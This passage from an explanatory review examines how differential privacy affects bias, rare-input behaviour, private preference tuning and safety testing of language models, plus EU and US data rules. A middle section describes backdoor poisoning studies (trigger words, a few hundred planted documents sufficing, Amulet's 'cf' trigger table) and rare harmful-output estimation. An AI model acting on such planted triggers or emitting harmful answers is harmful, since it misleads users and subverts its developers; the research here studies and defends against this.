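Srivastava and colleagues conclude that differential privacy amplifies bias. Under differential privacy, the difference in toxicity between completions about women and those about men was three to five times as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the difference grew as privacy weakened, and one would expect it to shrink if noise were the cause. At ε = 3, completions about women were 1.8 times as toxic as those about men, about the same ratio as with ordinary fine-tuning, because toxicity had risen for both.

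A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the private model may have learned less from Wikipedia. The last column shows that ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made the model less stereotyped, while the private model at ε = 3 was almost exactly as stereotyped as before fine-tuning. Learning less doesn't explain why toxicity for female prompts rose above its original level.

They also found that sentences full of female words produced larger gradients than sentences full of male words, and that private training widened the difference. Clipping therefore removed more of what the model could have learned from the sentences with female words. Their remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often as doctors. In one test at ε = 50, the difference in toxicity was 0.027 without privacy,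 0.098 with it, and 0.065 with privacy and augmentation, so augmentation removed about half of the increase. The swapped copies may also weaken the privacy guarantee, because each original sentence now influences two training examples. The true ε can be up to twice the stated one unless the privacy accounting treats the pair as a unit.

Results differed for a model pretrained with differential privacy. Tenorio and colleagues compared that model, VaultGemma, with two ordinary models, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on ten benchmarks. In pairs of sentences that differ only in a stereotype, VaultGemma chose the stereotyped sentence 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% and 64.3% for the ordinary models. When a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, such as a doctor and a nurse, it chose the stereotyped reading 50.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% and 62.1%. When grammar alone determined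 whom the pronoun referred to, all three models scored about 62%.

Results for open-ended text generation were mixed. On one set of prompts, 3.0% of VaultGemma's completions about Black people and 2.2% of those about White people were toxic, compared with 5.3% and 3.2% for Gemma 3. On other measures, a model trained without differential privacy had the smaller gap between groups. The tests with tables and multiple-choice questions were uninformative because all three models often scored close to chance.

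The two studies are compatible if differential privacy mainly weakens what a model learns from its private data. VaultGemma's private data were web text, which is full of stereotypes, while DistilGPT2's were Wikipedia articles, which reduced the model's stereotypes. Neither study tested this explanation directly. VaultGemma's neutrality may also be partly due to weaker world knowledge, which would move its score on the pronoun test closer to 50%.

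### Private preference tuning

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on people's judgments about which answers are better. These judgments can be sensitive, for instance when users rate answers about their health or religion. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the usual process in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers.
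2. In reward modeling, annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give the preferred kind of answer a higher score.
3. In reinforcement learning, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

Private data can enter all three stages of alignment, as example answers in the first, comparisons in the second, and users' prompts in the third. Some tasks don't need comparisons. For example, a developer who wants a model to write positive text can use an existing sentiment classifier as the reward model. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) clips gradients and adds noise at each stage. If each stage uses ε = 2 and the same person's data go into all three, the total can reach 6. If each person's data go into only one stage,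 the total stays at 2, but each stage has fewer examples.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds privacy protection only to reward learning. This protects the human preference comparisons as long as later stages don't use them again, because nothing computed from a private reward model can reveal more about them than the model itself does. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to the non-private version across several benchmarks and model families, under a strict privacy guarantee for preferences.

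An average score over a benchmark can hide the loss of a preference that few annotators hold. How much private tuning weakens such preferences has to be inferred from how the noise works. The effect is easy to calculate for randomized response, the label-flipping method in Sanyal and colleagues' example, which keeps each annotator's choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, 27% of choices flip. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time on some kind of question. After the flips, A still wins about 64% of comparisons on average. With 2,000 comparisons, A is almost certain to win a majority. With 20, the chance that it fails to do so rises from 0.3% without the flips to 15% with them.

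At ε = 4, fewer than 2% of choices flip, and the risk is almost back to its original level. The model should therefore have the most trouble learning a rare preference about a distinct kind of question, such as how to discuss a minority religion's customs, when the privacy budget is strict. If annotators split 95 to 5 on the same question, the minority view loses even without privacy protection, because the model learns a single ranking for everyone.

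### Why the unit of protection matters

As with John Doe's 30 hospital visits, a guarantee for single examples protects people unequally. At ε = 1, a user who contributes 100 messages has an ε of up to 100, which is no protection at all. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compare two ways to protect whole users:

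- Group privacy starts from example-level training and multiplies the budget by the number of examples per user. If every user may contribute at most 10 messages, a user-level ε of 8 requires an example-level ε of 0.8.
- User-wise DP-SGD combines all of a user's gradients in a step and clips the result once, so a person with 100 messages can move the model no further than a person with 1.

The 2019 federated model of Reddit posts applied differential privacy per participant, by clipping each participant's changes to the model. This was not possible for VaultGemma because most web text has no clear owner. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a single sequence, so someone whose address appears in 50 sequences has an ε of up to 100 for that fact.

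User-level protection can help or hurt a small group, depending on who writes the most. Suppose 10 people who write in a minority dialect contribute 100 messages each, and 1,000 other users contribute 10 each. The dialect makes up 9% of the messages but 1% of the users, so switching from message-level to user-level clipping could cut its influence to about a ninth. If a few prolific majority writers had supplied most of the data, the same change would increase the dialect's influence.

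The choice between protecting records and protecting users matters more for preference data, since a few annotators often supply thousands of comparisons each. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* protects single records and leaves user-level protection to future work. If 40 annotators all took part in each of 100 training steps, user-level protection at ε = 8 would require noise in each step about six times the most that one annotator could contribute. If 38 of them agreed, their combined signal could be about six times the noise, while the signal from the other two could be at most a third of it. Repeating the steps would recover some of the two annotators' signal, but recruiting more people who share their preference would help far more than collecting more comparisons from the same two.

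## What this means for reliable behavior on rare inputs

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, includes making them act as intended on unusual inputs. Privacy protection could make this harder, because developers often have only a few examples of the right response to an unusual situation, and clipping, noise and suppression weaken what a model learns from a few examples. The evidence for this effect is strong in image classifiers and much weaker in language models. The same effect also blocks some attacks. Checking for failures on rare inputs takes many tests of each kind of input, and privacy rules can keep testers from getting the information they need.

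### Rare failures at scale

Developers usually train a model to reduce its average error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can leave the model producing very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. A model can also, on rare occasions, fail on an ordinary input because it chooses its words partly at random. Under heavy use, both kinds of failure happen regularly. A model that fails on one query in a million will fail about once a day if it receives a million queries a day.

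Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A second program judged the answers, so the higher figures depend heavily on its accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

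Rare failures clearly occur without privacy protection, since VaultGemma is the only known public language model with private pretraining. But privacy protection may make them more common.

### The argument and the averaging problem

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on 67,000 past conversations between patients and nurses, so that it can advise patients online. In 67 of them, a man describes a breast lump and the nurse tells him to come in for an examination. In most of the others, patients with minor complaints hear that they can wait. The argument that privacy protection endangers a patient like John Doe has four steps:

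1. The model learns the right response to Doe mainly from those 67 conversations.
2. Privacy protection weakens the lesson. DP-SGD clips the gradients from the 67 conversations and covers them with noise, while suppression might delete some of the conversations or remove the patient's sex.
3. The model gives Doe the common answer and tells him to wait.
4. Its average score barely changes, so the hospital does not notice.

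A large loss of accuracy on rare inputs can barely change a model's average score. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are of a rare kind, and that privacy protection lowers a model's accuracy on them from 98% to 77%, a drop about as large as the one in the original digit experiment. If accuracy on all other inputs stays at 98%, overall accuracy falls by 0.021 percentage points, to 97.979%. With a million inputs a day, failures on the rare kind rise from 20 to 230 a day.

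A larger general test would not help much. Among 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, about 10 would be of the rare kind, and the private model would make about two more mistakes on them than the ordinary one. Each model would make about 200 mistakes in total, and chance typically moves that total by 14. A test of 100 of these rare inputs would show the difference, with about 2 mistakes from the ordinary model and 23 from the private one, but testers can only run it if they have thought of that kind of input.

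### What planted examples show about language models

The best evidence on how many examples a language model needs to learn an unusual response comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants documents in the training data that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger phrase and act normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

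The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

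A prompt containing the trigger is a rare input, so an ordinary language model can evidently learn a specific response to a rare input from a few hundred examples. Natural situations may be harder to learn because they seldom come with a phrase that appears nowhere else.

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested how DP-SGD affects whether a model learns a rule that an attacker plants in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 67,349 short texts from film reviews to label each text as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the texts and gave them the label the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's label to test texts that contained "cf".

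| Planted texts | Share of data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 planted texts, the ordinary model learned the intended behavior almost perfectly, while the private models hardly learned it at all. At ε = 8, accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 95.9% to 94.2%, so an engineer who saw only that figure would not know that the model had hardly learned the behavior.

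DP-SGD applies the same clipping and noise to 67 genuine conversations as to 67 planted texts, so the hospital's model could likewise fail to learn about men with breast lumps. The comparison is imperfect because the film-review model could learn what "cf" meant only from the planted texts, while the hospital's model could learn part of what it needs for Doe from other conversations about lumps. The film-review model also chose between only two labels, whereas a chatbot writes free text.

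Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by group privacy, the rule that a guarantee weakens as the number of records grows. They cite a bound under which an attacker must change at least

(1/ε) · log τ

records to reduce the attack's cost by a factor of τ. But at ε = 1, the bound allows 67 records to reduce the cost by a factor of e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, which is no limit in practice. As in the digit experiments, the clipping and noise in this particular setup are a more likely reason for the attack's failure with 67 texts. If so, better training settings might let a private model learn more from 67 genuine examples, and would then also let in more of what an attacker plants.

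### What remains an inference

The evidence that private training weakens what models learn from rare examples comes mostly from classifiers, including the language model that labeled film reviews. Applying it to chatbot behavior is an inference. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether privately trained language models know rare facts, and other researchers have tested them for stereotypes and memorized text. None of these experiments measured whether a model follows a safety rule that it has seen only a few times. The expected loss of rare preferences in private preference tuning has also been calculated but not measured.

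Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one language model with and without differential privacy, choosing the best settings for each version separately. The training data would include safe responses to several unusual situations, with 10 examples for some, 100 for others and 1,000 for the rest. The researchers would then describe the same situations in new words and count how often each version responded safely.

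The argument would be stronger if the private model did much worse than the ordinary one in situations with few examples and about as well in the others. It would be weaker if the two models did equally well everywhere, or if the private model were worse by a similar amount everywhere. The test should also separate situations that a general rule covers from exceptions to the rule, since a model can handle situations the rule covers without having seen examples of them.

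### Benefits of the same limit, and ways around it

The limit that reduces what a model learns from rare examples also keeps it from memorizing Doe's medical history. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, the limit also prevented a small group of planted texts from controlling the model's behavior. If a hospital turned off privacy protection so that its model could learn more from its 67 conversations, it would also make the model easier to attack with the same number of planted ones.

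Other defenses against planted examples do not limit learning in this way. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that a language model rates as out of place. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 7% and 8% at every level of planting tested, and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. It worked so well partly because the trigger word "cf" is unusual in a film review. ONION might also delete uncommon surnames or dialect words, which would bring back some of the harm to small groups, but the experiment did not test this.

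Developers can also protect a rare lesson without giving up differential privacy:

- They can collect more examples from different people. In the film-review experiment, a lesson with 3,367 examples survived private training almost intact.
- They can write examples that contain no personal data, such as invented conversations with men who have breast lumps. After private training on patients' records, the hospital could fine-tune the model on the invented ones without clipping or noise, and the patients' guarantee would still hold.

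Later training can also weaken a behavior learned from rare examples. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models and then continued training them on ordinary text, the backdoor slowly weakened. If a hospital teaches a model the rare response early and then trains it on thousands of routine conversations, the model might lose some of that response even without privacy protection.

A general rule may cover a case that few training examples describe. A chatbot that has learned to send anyone with an unexplained lump for an examination will give Doe the right answer even if it has never seen a conversation with a man about breast cancer. Sanyal and colleagues' results fit this idea, since private training did not always widen the accuracy gap for rare kinds of photographs.

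In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) trained models without differential privacy to find 12 conditions common in old age in Scottish hospital summaries. When the labels also recorded details, such as whether a condition was only suspected, the data contained nine examples of suspected malnutrition, and the best model's F1 score for malnutrition was 0.36. With all the variants merged into one label, the score was 0.61. Merging lets a model learn about rare variants from common ones, but it also makes the task easier, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from this shared learning.

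Angell and colleagues got less encouraging results when they reworded requests without trying to trick the model. The probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A model that had fully learned a general rule against helping with such requests would be less sensitive to their wording.

As far as published sources show, developers of the leading general-purpose models do not train them with differential privacy throughout. *VaultGemma* describes its model, which has only 1 billion parameters, as the largest open-weight model trained that way from the start. The concern is therefore more relevant to smaller models that hospitals, banks or phone companies train or fine-tune on private records, and to models trained on data that a publisher has suppressed, coarsened or redacted.

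### How many tests it takes

A developer can check whether a model handles a rare kind of input by testing it on examples of that kind. If the model's failure rate on these inputs is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

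| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could still be up to | Failures per million such inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% thus takes 300 tests, all of which must succeed. With one failure in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The rule applies to each kind of input separately, so a developer who wants this assurance for ten groups of patients needs 300 tests for each. If one group supplies 0.1% of inputs, a random sample needs about 300,000 inputs to include 300 from that group.

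The hospital has only 67 conversations with men who have breast lumps. If it set 20 aside for testing and the model got all of them right, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and the model would have nearly a third fewer examples to learn from.

The test cases must also be independent. Guellil and colleagues' 2,040 summaries came from 200 patients, about ten each, so their 409 test summaries describe at most 200 people. A model that handles one summary of a patient well will probably handle the patient's next one well too. The 409 summaries therefore give less assurance than summaries of 409 different patients would.

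Researchers have found ways to estimate some failure rates with fewer tests. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each such answer counts as 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 tries, the altered model would give the answer about 100 times, for a total of 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the original model's rate. Testing the original model 500 times would most likely show no failures. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting.

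In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict failures among many more queries. For each test query, they measured the probability of a bad answer, even if the model had never given one. They found that the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries in a regular pattern, which they could extend to larger numbers.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries can thus reveal a risk of bad answers in a release that handles 100,000, even if the test produces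 none.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, based on tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, were within a factor of 10 of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

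These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and they use only the ten riskiest test queries. This is a serious weakness for small groups, because if a kind of input makes up one in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of containing none. The forecast would then extend the pattern from other kinds of input and provide no information about this one. Angell and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, since someone still has to supply the input.

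### Testing without knowing who is in which group

Testing a system on a demographic group requires knowing who belongs to it, and privacy rules often keep that information from testers. Guellil and colleagues wanted to check whether their models worked equally well for patients of different ages, ethnic groups, incomes and languages. The organizations that controlled the data did not let them link the summaries to patient identifiers, because someone might have used the link to identify patients, so the researchers could not compare any groups.

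The restriction also made the study's overall results less reliable. Without identifiers, the researchers could not keep each patient's summaries together in either the training data or the test data. A model may have been trained on one summary of a patient and tested on a very similar one, which would make it look better than it is. But even with identifiers, the study would have been too small to test most groups. A group that made up 5% of the 200 patients would have had ten people, and ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

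In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect only the personal information they need for their legal mission, a principle called data minimization. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined how agencies responded to a 2021 presidential order to check whether their programs treated groups equally. Of the 25 agencies that filed plans, 21 named missing demographic data as a substantial obstacle. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link records and two to run surveys, but 13 described their plans only partly or in general terms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Privacy Act remains in force.

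Gupta and colleagues found other obstacles. The Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to add a question about race to a government form. In a 2018 survey of federal agencies, 47 of 79 respondents said laws against sharing data limited their ability to link records. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture recorded people's race based on their appearance when the information was missing. A test that relies on such guesses can put people in the wrong groups, which tends to hide differences between the groups.

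Their main remedy is to let agencies link records for this purpose but keep the data away from the officials who make decisions about individuals. The Treasury's tax analysts, for example, could receive census data on race that the Internal Revenue Service's auditors could not see. This protects people from misuse of the race labels, but it does not create more records for a small group. The figures the analysts publish may also need protection, and suppressing small counts can hide a disparity or create a false one.

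European Union law generally forbids the use of especially sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not in this category. The EU's AI Act already had an exception that let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, use such data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

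Testers may use the sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary, and only under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Testers limit the reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- They control and document who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends.
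- They record why they needed it.

A developer who wants to test a small group could often meet the first condition, since anonymization tends to remove the records that such a test requires. The deletion rule may cause more difficulty, because a new version of a model can fail on a group that the old version handled well, and a developer who has deleted the labels will have to collect them again. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor.

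The extended exception allows these tests but does not require them. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but only from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessity", which the Parliament and the member states raised to "strict necessity".

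Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended allowing this use only where it was strictly necessary and the risk from bias was serious enough. The digital rights group EDRi still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The rules may change again, because the EU is negotiating amendments to its general data protection law. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a German news page, reports that member states agreed on their position in October 2026.

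Testers can avoid sensitive data by writing the inputs themselves. Xiao and colleagues put names typical of different groups into identical medical notes, so they did not need to know any real patient's race. The hospital could likewise write 300 messages from invented men with breast lumps and check that the model tells every one of them to come in. Passing this test would rule out a failure rate above 1% for messages like those, but real patients may describe their symptoms in ways the testers did not think of.
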